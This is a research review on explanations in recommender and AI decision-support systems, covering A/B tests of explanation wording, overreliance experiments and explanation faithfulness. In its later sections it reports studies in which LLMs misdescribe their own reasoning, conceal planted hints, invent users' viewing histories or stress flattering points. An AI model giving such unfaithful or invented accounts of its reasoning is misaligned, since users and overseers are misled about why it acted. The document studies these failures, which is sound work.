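| What the explanation added | Example for coffee | Chose a sustainable option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about sustainability | It matches your taste for dark roasts | 51% |
| The plain fact | It has recycled packaging | 54% |
| The benefit of that fact | Its packaging helps reduce landfill waste | 69% |
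| What other people did | Other customers chose it for its packaging | 67% |

The examples in the table are shortened. Stating the fact alone did not significantly change people's choices, but describing its benefit or saying that others had chosen the product did. The pattern was similar for coffee and hotels, even though hotels cost more and people usually think harder about choosing them.

The three groups that read about sustainability also saw a badge on the sustainable options. The researchers added the badge after text alone had a much weaker effect in a pilot. The rise from 51% to 69% therefore reflects both the badge and the text. The rise from 54% to 69% is a fairer measure of the wording's effect because both groups saw the badge, but the same wording might have less effect without one.

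The researchers had an LLM from a different company check the environmental claims in 790 explanations against the products' verified features, and it found support for 99.2% of the explanations. This check did not cover the claims about other people. The LLM that wrote the explanations received the participant's preferences and the product's features, but no data on what other customers had bought. As in the WeChat experiments, a statement about other people's choices affected behaviour even though it was not based on any actual choices.

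People's opinions of the explanations did not predict what they chose. On a seven-point scale, participants rated explanations with the plain fact 0.47 points more helpful for choosing than explanations that did not mention sustainability, and explanations that described the benefit 0.50 points more helpful. But only the description of the benefit changed many choices. A company that relied on a questionnaire would have concluded that the two explanations worked about equally well.

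Participants in the experiment did not buy the coffee or stay at the hotel, and the options were so evenly matched that a small influence could change which one people chose. Halimeh and colleagues note that attempts to steer people's behaviour often have much smaller effects in large real-world programmes than in academic studies.

### The tests compared

| Test | Assigned at random | Compared with | Length | Effect | Did only the explanation change? |
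| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kong and colleagues, Netflix | Members | No explanation | 5 weeks | Sessions with a play up 0.3%, viewing of new titles up 0.2% (relative) | Apparently, but it also described the title |
| Wang and colleagues, eBay | Site traffic | Other products with category labels | Not reported | Click-through rate up 5.91%, conversion up 7.20% (relative) | No, the products changed too |
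| Zhang's thesis, recommended products | Browser users | A stock phrase, or no explanation | Not reported | 4.34% clicked, against 3.22% and 3.20% | No, a word cloud came with it |
| Zhang's thesis, product on the page | Browser users | No reasons | Not reported | 6.4% added to cart, against 5.1% | Apparently |
| Gai and Klesse, first WeChat test | Articles | A category label | 31 weekdays | 0.72% clicked, against 0.51% | Yes, but on different articles |
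| Gai and Klesse, second WeChat test | Articles | "Similar to this article" | 33 days | 1.01% clicked, against 0.88% (not significant without adjustment) | Yes, but on different articles |
| Halimeh and colleagues | Participants | The plain fact | One sitting | 69% and 67% chose a sustainable option, against 54% | Yes |

The two studies that compared wordings most directly, by Gai and Klesse and by Halimeh and colleagues, had no baseline group that saw the same recommendations without any explanation. They show that some explanations persuade better than others, but not whether explaining is better than saying nothing. Netflix's test provides the best evidence on that question, and it found a very small increase.

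### The gap between behaviour and trust

The results of these tests don't include how much people trusted the recommender, so trust could have risen, fallen or stayed the same as clicks and purchases increased. Trust and these behaviors don't always change together, and they didn't with the review-based explanations that Züllig and colleagues tested.

Behaviour and trust may move in opposite directions. Halimeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Alves and colleagues as evidence that steering people's choices can work at first but lower their opinion of the recommender and make them less inclined to keep using it. A short A/B test would record the early gain but end before the later loss appeared.

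This matters more when a company uses such tests to decide what to tell people. Zhang and Chen describe a 2018 method by McInerney and colleagues that learns both what to recommend and which explanations each user responds to. It did better than the best fixed order of explanations. But a system that learns only from responses cannot distinguish an explanation that informed someone from one that merely persuaded them. It would also learn to use "People who like this also like" wherever that phrase brings more clicks, whether or not anyone had liked the item.

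A company could measure trust by asking a random sample of users in each group a few neutral questions. It could also track how experience affects behaviour, such as whether people take the next suggestion after a bad one. If explanations build trust, people who see them should be more willing to take that next suggestion.

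## Whether explanations help people judge advice correctly

Suppose a customer gets 100 pieces of advice from a company, 80 right and 20 wrong, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| All advice accepted | 66 | 83 |
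| Gap between the two rates | 20 points | 10 points |

The customer has become worse at telling good advice from bad. She used to accept right advice 20 percentage points more often than wrong advice, and now the gap is 10 points. A company that counted only acceptances would still conclude that the explanations worked, because the total rose from 66 to 83.

She could still be better off with the explanations, which led her to 12 more good items and 5 more bad ones. She is worse off only if a bad item harms her more than 2.4 times as much as a good one benefits her. That is more likely with a tent, which can ruin a holiday if it leaks, than with a song, which wastes three minutes if it disappoints.

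Accuracy scores can hide the problem too. If each piece of advice answers a yes-or-no question, she gets the right answer by rejecting a wrong one. She is then right 66 times without explanations (accepting 56 right answers and rejecting 10 wrong ones) and 73 times with them (accepting 68 and rejecting 5). Her score rose only because most of the advice was right, and she would have scored 80 by accepting all of it unread. If only half the advice had been right, explanations would have lowered her score from 60% to 55%, assuming she accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

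To tell whether explanations help people judge advice correctly, researchers need to know which advice was right and report separately how often people accepted right advice and wrong advice. For films and books, the closest thing to a right answer is a person's own opinion after watching or reading them.

### Early tests with films and books

In 2000, Herlocker and colleagues ran two experiments with MovieLens users, one on acceptance of recommendations and one on the quality of people's choices. In the first, 78 people imagined having a free evening and seven dollars for the cinema. They saw 21 recommendations, each with a different explanation display, and rated how likely they would be to see each film from 1 to 7. The two displays that added no information averaged about 4.5.

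A bar chart that grouped the neighbours' ratings into good, middling and bad scored highest, at 5.25. A statement of how often MovieLens had been right for the user came next, at 5.19. A more detailed graph, which also showed how similar each neighbour was to the user, scored 4.36, slightly below the displays with no information, although that similarity is part of what a user needs to catch a bad recommendation. The film's average rating among all users scored lowest, at 3.94.

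The bar chart had an advantage that had little to do with its design. In *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations*, Tintarev and Masthoff (2008) point out that MovieLens ratings lean towards the positive, so the bar for "good" will usually be tall. Nobody in the experiment watched a film, so a high score shows that a display made people more willing to go, whether or not they would have liked the film.

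Herlocker and colleagues' second experiment tested whether explanations improved users' decisions. Users of the live site reported whether they had seen particular films and whether they thought they had decided correctly. The 743 reports, from 210 users, could neither confirm nor rule out an improvement. Still, 86% of respondents to an exit survey wanted the site to add the explanations.

Bilgic and Mooney argued in 2005 that an explanation should help people make an informed judgement rather than sell them the item. Their experiment used 34 people and 53 book recommendations. Participants saw three explanations of each book, with the title and author hidden, and rated the book out of five based on each one. Then they read about the book online and rated it again.

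| Explanation | Rating from the explanation | Rating after reading about the book | Difference | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbours' ratings | 4.49 | 3.75 | +0.74 | −0.02 |
| Keywords | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Influence of the user's own past ratings | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

The chart of neighbours' ratings, the kind of explanation that had done best in 2000, made people overrate books by about three quarters of a star. It also did not help them predict which books they would like, since their two ratings were uncorrelated. Keyword explanations helped a little. The correlation for the influence explanation could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

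The zeros in the table make people's ratings look more accurate than they were, because some people overrated a book, others underrated it, and the errors cancelled out. For both keywords and influence, the differences between the two ratings had a standard deviation of more than one star, which is a lot on a five-star scale.

Reading about a book is also a poor substitute for reading it. If online reviews lean towards praise, an explanation that makes people overrate a book will look more accurate than it is, because the reviews make them overrate it too. This bias would have reduced the measured overestimate from the neighbour chart, so the overestimate is probably real.

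### Personalized explanations

Tintarev and Masthoff first tested personalized explanations in 2008. Their 46 participants each rated ten randomly chosen films, including some a recommender would not have suggested. One group saw a generic fact, such as that the film was in a top-100 list. Another saw randomly chosen features of the film, and a third saw the features that each participant had said mattered most to them. Participants then read reviews on Amazon and rated the films again.

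Tintarev and Masthoff later repeated the test with other films and with cameras, and then ran a version in which people watched short films. The table shows the average size of the change in rating on a seven-point scale. Smaller numbers mean people judged the item more accurately from the explanation.

| Study | Generic fact | Features, not personalized | Features, personalized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
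| Films, 46 people | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| More films, 33 people | – | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Cameras, 47 people | 1.77 | 1.14 | 1.88 |
| Short films watched, 48 people | 1.09 | 1.78 | 1.69 |

Personalization made judgements clearly worse only for cameras, yet the camera buyers rated the personalized explanations higher (3.27 out of 7, compared with 2.38). Tintarev and Masthoff suggest that mentioning a favourite actor may raise people's hopes for a film that then disappoints them, for example because the actor has a minor role.

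People notice when personalization is missing. One participant in the 2008 study had named Stanley Kubrick as a favourite director, but the explanation for a Kubrick film did not mention him. The participant wrote that "a loss of trust happened here". The same design can please people and keep their trust while making them worse at choosing.

This measure can make an explanation look effective even when it gives people almost no information. The generic fact in the last row of the table has the best score, but people who saw it declined to rate the film 29% of the time, and the average leaves out those cases. Many of the others chose the middle of the scale, and an initial rating of 4 out of 7 can't be wrong by more than 3 points.

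Explanations did at least help people form an opinion. Participants declined to rate a short film 36% of the time when they saw only its title, and 16% of the time after an explanation.

On average, people in these studies underrated items after reading the explanation. This is probably less harmful than overrating them. Tintarev and Masthoff had earlier found that people consider overestimates less helpful than underestimates, and mind overestimates most when the product is expensive.

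### Tilting the explanation on purpose

Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023), researchers at Google, tested more directly whether explanations can lead people to worse choices. In *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, they tried to mislead people who were choosing films. The 129 participants marked which of 400 films they had seen and how much they had liked them. A combination of three recommenders then ranked the films each person had not seen. In each of 12 rounds, participants chose one of three films, one each from the top, middle and bottom thirds of their ranking.

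Crowd workers had picked out short positive and negative points from reviews, such as "full of action" or "low budget effects". Balanced explanations contained two of each, while tilted ones contained three or four points on one side and at most one on the other.

| Explanations shown | Chose the top-ranked film | Chose the middle film | Chose the bottom-ranked film |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43% | 31% | 26% |
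| All balanced | 40% | 28% | 32% |
| Top-ranked film tilted to bad points | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| Middle film tilted to good points | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| Bottom-ranked film tilted to good points | 36% | 27% | 38% |
| Bottom-ranked film tilted to bad points | 50% | 29% | 21% |

Balog and colleagues report that explanations stressing bad points cut choices of the best film by 9%, and that explanations stressing good points raised choices of the worst by almost 19%. These relative changes amount to shifts of about 3 and 6 percentage points. Each figure has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, so neither shift is convincing alone. The middle film gained the most, rising from 28% to 42% of choices when its explanation stressed its good points.

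Tilting explanations could also help people. When the explanation of the bottom-ranked film gave mostly bad points, half of all choices went to the top-ranked film. A shop that listed the faults of its weaker products might steer customers to better ones.

"Best" here means only the film that the recommenders predicted the person would like most. Even with no explanations, participants picked that film 43% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Nobody watched the films, so some people who picked a lower-ranked one may have chosen well. The experiment does show that choosing which true statements to show people can change which film they pick.

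The format also mattered. Half of the explanations listed the points beside thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons, and the other half presented the same points in sentences written by an LLM. The difference between good and bad tilts was generally larger with the icons. Fluent text seems to have made the balance of good and bad points harder to see.

### Decisions that have a right answer

Experiments on decision-support systems can measure mistakes directly, and many early ones found that explanations made people more accurate. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that in all the studies it compared, the AI would have done better alone than with a person making the final decision. In one study, people identifying fake hotel reviews were 51% accurate by themselves, the AI was 87% accurate, and the two together were 75% accurate. When the AI is much more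 accurate than the person, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise their accuracy, whether or not they can spot its errors.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. The 1,626 participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. For the reviews, bonuses began at 90% accuracy and the AI was right 84% of the time, so nobody could earn one by copying it.

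Every group with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the answer and confidence, and 88% with an explanation added. The explanations made no significant difference on any of the three tasks. On the reviews, explanations written by a person did no better than the AI's own, so poor wording was probably not why the explanations failed to help.

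The averages combined two opposite effects. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate when it was wrong on beer reviews and logic questions. On book reviews, though, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could see the AI's mistakes there without help, and Bansal and colleagues think this may have taught them to rely on it less.

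The researchers also had the AI argue for its second choice whenever it was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve, since people can suspect an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

Stating the system's confidence is much simpler than explaining its answer. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 people who guessed from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants saw a message that showed how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. These participants relied on the AI more when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to rely on it less when its confidence was below 60%. Participants who didn't see the message relied on the AI about equally whatever its confidence.

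Better-placed trust didn't make people more accurate. They also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI, so their own guesses were no better than its uncertain predictions. In a follow-up, participants saw a SHAP chart of how each fact about the person had affected the prediction. The chart didn't improve their accuracy or their sense of when to rely on the AI. Only nine people saw it, though, so this experiment could easily have missed a benefit.

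### Making people think first

Perhaps the explanations are good enough, but people don't think about them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and listed the ingredients it had recognized. It was wrong a quarter of the time, always because it had missed the main source of carbohydrates. A careful participant could have caught every error by comparing the list with the photograph.

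Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once. To make the others think, the researchers required each of them to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

| When the AI was wrong | Picked the right ingredient | Accepted the AI's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Explanation shown at once | 8% | 64% |
| Made to think first | 27% | 48% |

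People who had to think first followed wrong AI advice less often, but on those questions they still did much worse than people who had no AI help. Across all questions, they picked the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% for people who had AI help but didn't have to think first. These results imply that having to think first made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%.

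The experiment had no group that saw suggestions without explanations. It therefore shows what happens when people have to think about an explanation, but not whether the explanation itself made them accept wrong advice.

Participants who said they trusted the AI more also accepted more of its wrong choices of ingredient, but not significantly more of its right ones, which is a problem for anyone who treats trust as a goal. Participants overall gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from the AI's mistakes, so a shop that chose its design by customer satisfaction would probably drop the 30-second wait.

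Buçinca and colleagues found that people who enjoy hard thinking gained more from having to think first. When the AI was wrong, these people's share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the rise was too small to rule out chance.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offered a more hopeful account of these failures in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In their view, people who get advice choose between accepting it, checking it and doing the task themselves. Accepting takes no effort, but people will check only if the benefit outweighs the effort, so an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier.

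Suppose one in five tent recommendations is wrong and a bad tent wastes £50. A check that always catches the error is then worth £10 on average. Most people would spend a minute on such a check, but few would spend an evening comparing reviews. If the advice is about which song to play next, even a minute is too long.

One possible reason explanations so often fail in experiments is that they don't make the AI's answer easier to check. If the question is about a written passage, reading the explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage. If the task is to estimate the calories in a meal, estimating them for each ingredient is no easier than estimating the total. In such cases, people who would have accepted the answer without checking it have no new reason to check.

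Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers, as in earlier research. On harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong answers with explanations than without. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced this overreliance more, and so did paying people more for correct answers. In the last study, people put a higher money value on explanations when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to understand.

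Buçinca and colleagues attribute overreliance to mental shortcuts, in which people form a general impression of the AI and stop judging each suggestion. If shortcuts were the only cause, a larger reward should change little, so the effect of payment suggests that incentives also matter. The two explanations are largely compatible, though, since money can prompt someone to stop using a shortcut.

Mazes are an unusually favourable test because anyone can check a route by following it. A shop's explanation can't show a customer whether a tent will suit her family, but she can quickly check some of its claims. She can compare "weighs 9 kg" with the specifications in a few seconds, and she can check "stands up to heavy rain" almost as easily if the shop links to a review about rain, although "perfect for your family trips" gives her nothing to check.

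In Łajewska and Balog's study, people switched to the better answer most often when each statement linked to its source, which fits this account. LLMs have made explanations much easier to read, but that helps people catch errors only if it also makes the claims easier to check.

### Measuring the first answer

Studies define overreliance differently. Buçinca and colleagues counted every case in which a person ended up with the AI's wrong answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases in which a person first gave the right answer and then changed it to the AI's wrong one. This excludes people who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice, since they did not rely on it.

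The narrower definition is fairer, but it requires people to answer before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis trace this approach to research on "judge-advisor systems", in which one party gives advice and another makes the final decision. Buçinca and colleagues also used answering first as a way to make people think, so measuring overreliance this way may reduce it. The procedure also differs from online shopping, where customers aren't asked to choose a product before they see a recommendation.

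### Newer experiments and advice from LLMs

Recent work has again found that explanations add little to accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence also changed and ended up out of line with their accuracy. The test statistics imply that only about 27 people took part, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm from explanations.

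Overreliance was probably not the main problem for these participants. The researchers had told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If that accuracy held for these questions, participants would have done far better by always following the AI. Those who were more confident in their own answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching by about 42%, which would lower a 50% chance of switching to about 37%.

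In two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, people often found an LLM's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer was wrong. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), who cite both studies in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that expertise should make a difference. For example, technical terms might convince a patient, while a doctor would notice the flawed reasoning behind them.

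People can find an explanation persuasive without accepting the answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam questions, the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers was 8 percentage points with no explanation, 17 with an argument for the answer, and 21 with either the full reasoning trace or arguments on both sides. Explanations widened the gap here, whereas they halved it in the invented example.

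The 2020 conclusion that explanations raise acceptance whether or not the advice is right therefore seems too strong for LLMs, at least when checking is possible and worth the effort, as it was for Palod and colleagues' participants. Someone choosing a tent, by contrast, usually has less knowledge of tents than the text appears to contain, and the consequences of a mistake come later.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that LLMs should give people arguments to weigh rather than final decisions. For example, a medical system could give the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and let the doctor choose. Palod and colleagues' result for arguments on both sides gives this idea some support. In a pilot by Bansal and colleagues, explaining both possible answers misled people less than explaining only the AI's choice, but it also helped them less when the AI was right.

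## How an explanation can persuade without being faithful

An explanation that persuades a customer to buy the wrong tent may be wrong about the tent, the customer, or how the recommender chose the tent. It can also mislead her even if every statement in it is true.

| Failure | Example message | The facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False statement about the item | "This tent weighs only 4 kg." | It weighs 9 kg. |
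| False statement about the user | "You loved your last camping trip." | She has never been camping. |
| Invented reason | "We chose it because it stands up to heavy rain." | It does, but the recommender had no data on rain. |
| Omission | "Because you like hiking." | She does, and it counted, but the tent came first because of its profit margin. |

False statements are factual errors, while invented reasons and omissions are failures of faithfulness. An explanation can have one kind of problem without the other. If a recommender wrongly infers that a customer likes camping from a wedding present she bought, "Because you like camping" is false about her but faithfully reports why the software made the recommendation. A shop could remove every false statement from its explanations and still mislead customers about why it recommends things.

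### A true reason that omits the deciding factor

Suppose a shop ranks items by relevance, a prediction of how well each one suits the customer, plus a bonus for profit margin. It sells two hiking tents. Tent A has a relevance of 0.80 and no bonus, and tent B has a relevance of 0.74 and a bonus of 0.10. The customer's interest in hiking contributes 0.30 to each tent's relevance.

| Calculation | Item A | Item B | Ranked first |
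| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything included | 0.80 | 0.84 | B |
| Without her interest in hiking | 0.50 | 0.54 | B |
| Without the profit margin | 0.80 | 0.74 | A |

"Because you like hiking" is true of B. Her interest in hiking raised B's score, and without it the shop might have shown her something else entirely. But her interest raised A's score by the same amount, so only the margin can explain why B beat A.

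If relevance is the probability that she would be happy with the tent, the bonus means 6 fewer satisfied customers out of every 100 like her. Any bonus above 0.06 would have put B first, and a payment from the manufacturer would have the same effect. The message would give her no reason to suspect that either had influenced the ranking.

Every explanation leaves something out, so an omission is not always a failure. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate, even if it doesn't report every step of the computation. By this standard, the shop could leave out a factor that moved the score by 0.001, but it would have to mention the margin.

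### Where unfaithful explanations come from

These failures can occur without any intent to deceive customers. One source is training models to imitate reviews. Sani and colleagues show an explanation for a film that began "i 'm not a big fan of mel gibson", which was not the recommender's opinion and was not known to be the reader's.

Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, tested six models on five categories of Amazon products, including toys, clothes and mobile phones. They used an LLM to split texts into single statements and judge whether the customer's real review supported each generated statement. The review supported only 4% to 33% of the statements on average, depending on the model and the category. Yet the generated texts scored 0.81 to 0.90 out of 1 on BERTScore, the measure of similar meaning on which a scrambled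 sentence also scored high.

An unsupported statement may still be true. If a model wrote that a sweater was true to size and the customer's review mentioned only its design, the statement counted as unsupported even if the sweater fitted perfectly. The low scores therefore overstate how many statements were false, though they show that the models' statements seldom matched what the customer cared about. *Rank, Don't Generate* (2026) proposes choosing from statements that reviewers made instead of writing new ones. That should prevent most invented claims about products, but a reviewer's praise still doesn't explain why the system recommended the product.

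A company can also end up with unfaithful explanations by choosing the ones that get the most clicks. Suppose "Because you like hiking" gets 5 clicks per 100 displays, and "You like hiking, and we earn more on this tent" gets 3. A program that keeps whichever message gets more clicks will drop the one that mentions earnings. The program doesn't need any information about why the recommender chose the tent, so it keeps a faithful message only if that message happens to get more clicks.

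Fine-tuning an LLM to suit individual customers may have a similar effect. In their survey of LLM recommenders, Wang and colleagues warn that such a model may stress an item's good points and play down its bad ones, because the good points appeal more to users. Each sentence can be correct while the explanation as a whole is too favourable. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a reward for objectivity during training.

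Developers often explain a complicated model with a post-hoc approximation, a simpler model that imitates its output, and they judge the approximation by how often the two agree. But two models can agree while relying on different factors. If nearly all of a shop's high-margin products happen to be hiking gear, the rule "recommend hiking gear" will match the shop's ranking very closely, even if the shop ranks products only by margin. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that an explanation can match every one of a model's predictions while citing a factor that the model never uses.

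### How accurately LLMs describe their own reasoning

When an LLM both chooses a product and explains the choice, the explanation can be unfaithful even though no second model has to infer the reasons, because LLMs often describe their own reasoning inaccurately.

In an early demonstration from 2023, summarised by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues arranged the example multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the answer in that position, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed reasons for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

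In 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated this kind of test on models trained to write out their reasoning before answering. They added a hint to each question, such as "the answer is C". The models usually gave the suggested answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a 2025 study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without that training. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 suggest that the result depends heavily on the test. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

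LLMs can misdescribe their reasoning even when nobody has planted a hint. Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the calculation worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

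Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion by asking whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. The test works as follows:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
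2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset, such as a patient who differs only in age and blood pressure.
3. Another LLM, acting as the observer, predicts how the model will answer the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The model answers the similar case, and the researchers check both predictions.

If the observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, or 30%. Across the 18 models, the measured reduction ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations contained useful information about the models' behaviour, but most of the errors remained.

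In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, which the stated principle can't explain.

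It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from information models have about themselves. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. These replacements removed 28% to 33% of the errors. The models' own explanations removed 30% to 36%, a small but consistent advantage of 2 to 4 percentage points.

The hint tests and the prediction test measure different things, so their results don't conflict. An LLM can give an observer a fairly good idea of its usual criteria and still fail to mention a particular influence. In the example of the two tents, that influence matters more than the usual criteria. The models in the prediction test also had no clear incentive to hide anything, whereas a shop that tells its LLM to favour high-margin products may not want customers to know.

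Researchers, too, often assume that LLMs' accounts of their reasoning are accurate. Barez and colleagues used an LLM to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on models that write out their reasoning. In 217 of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the computation.

### Whether people notice

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether knowledgeable people would notice a misleading explanation of a bail model, which predicts whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime if released. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail, and asked which facts about a defendant the model should and shouldn't use. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to consider whether the defendant had previously been in jail or missed a court date.

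The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring past jail terms and missed court dates. Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it. All three explanations matched at least 97% of the model's predictions.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
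| --- | --- |
| The model itself | 9% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four | 70% |
| An explanation with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

The most trusted explanation combined an omission with an invented reason. Each group had only about ten students, but the difference between 9% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Practising judges might be harder to fool, though nothing in the explanations would have shown them that they were being misled.

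Letting people ask questions did help. Six other students could request different explanations of the same model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to be conclusive, but the approach makes sense because it let the students look for the factor that worried them.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) used a film recommender that finds a path from a film the user has watched to a new one, such as a shared genre. An LLM then wrote explanations from different sets of information. In one version it received the true path. In another it received only the recommended film's title, a note that the user was not an expert, and an instruction to make the system more transparent. Without the path or the user's viewing history, the LLM made up a viewing history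 or a favourite genre.

The researchers asked 216 people to rate explanations from 1 to 5 on six questions, including whether the explanation convinced them to watch the film. Of the five versions tested, explanations written without the true information had the highest average score across all six questions (3.63), and those written from the true path alone had the lowest (3.12). The versions differed significantly on every question.

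The results suggest that withholding the user's real viewing history from the writer did not lower the ratings, but they do not show that people prefer falsehoods. The explanations based on the path alone averaged one sentence of about 28 words, and participants generally rated longer explanations higher. The other three versions, whose writer had the viewing history, scored between 3.49 and 3.57, only slightly below the version without it. Participants also judged recommendations made for somebody else, so they were less likely than the actual user to notice an invented favourite genre.

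Wardatzky and colleagues also had 14 LLMs rate the explanations, and on average they too rated the version based on the true path lowest. A company that screens explanations with LLM judges, as Netflix does, therefore has to give the judges the facts to check against.

*HELM* (Mehta, 2026) found a gap between how accurate explanations seem and how accurate they are. Twelve experts in film, books or food rated recommendations from several systems. They gave GPT-4's explanations 4.02 out of 5 for reflecting the real rationale without made-up content, but an automated check against product data found the explanations only 81.7% factually accurate. A conventional recommender's template-based explanations were 97.1% accurate, yet the experts rated them lower, at 3.78.

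Mehta states that 18.3% of GPT-4's explanations contained factual errors, but the paper's formula gives the share of individual claims that the check confirmed. The remaining 18.3% may include claims that nobody could check, and one explanation could contain several errors. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and the paper has mistakes in its references. The paper is weak evidence for any particular error rate, though its main finding agrees with the results from Wardatzky and colleagues.

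### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

If readers can't recognise an unfaithful explanation, somebody has to test it against the system. The most direct test is to remove the factor that the explanation cites:

1. Record the recommendation and the reason given for it.
2. Remove the cited factor from the data, leave everything else alone and run the recommender again.
3. Check whether the recommendation changes.
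4. Do the same with factors that the explanation does not cite.

In the example of the two tents, B still ranks ahead of A when the customer's interest in hiking is removed, so the test shows that "Because you like hiking" is an inadequate reason for preferring B. But the result depends on which change the tester looks for. Suppose the shop also sells a camping stove with a score of 0.60 that doesn't depend on an interest in hiking. Without that interest, B's score falls to 0.54 and the stove takes first place. A tester who only checks whether B loses first place will conclude that the explanation is faithful.

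Step 4 matters because removing the cited factor can reveal an invented reason, but to find an omission, the tester has to remove the factor that the explanation left out. Outsiders usually can't do this. They can create a new account without any hiking purchases, but they can't remove profit margin as a factor and may not know that the system uses it.

*From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) uses the removal test to produce explanations. It looks for past purchases or views whose removal would push the top recommendation off the list, then has an LLM write an explanation from them. The cited items therefore affected the recommendation. But the search covers only the user's own history, so it would miss any effect of the item's profit margin.

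Removing a genuine reason can also make it look irrelevant. If a user's past ratings overlap, deleting one may not change the recommendation because the others still support it. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem in LLMs, which can reach an answer in several ways at once. If a tester deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an LLM's written reasoning about the square root of 144, the model may still answer 12 because it has memorised the square root.

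With LLMs, a test can also make an unfaithful explanation look faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change an LLM's answer, and that the same input can produce different answers on different runs. If the answer changes when a tester removes a cited phrase, the cause may be the odd wording left behind or variation between runs. Testers can partly guard against this by repeating the test and by making equally large changes to parts of the input that the explanation doesn't mention.

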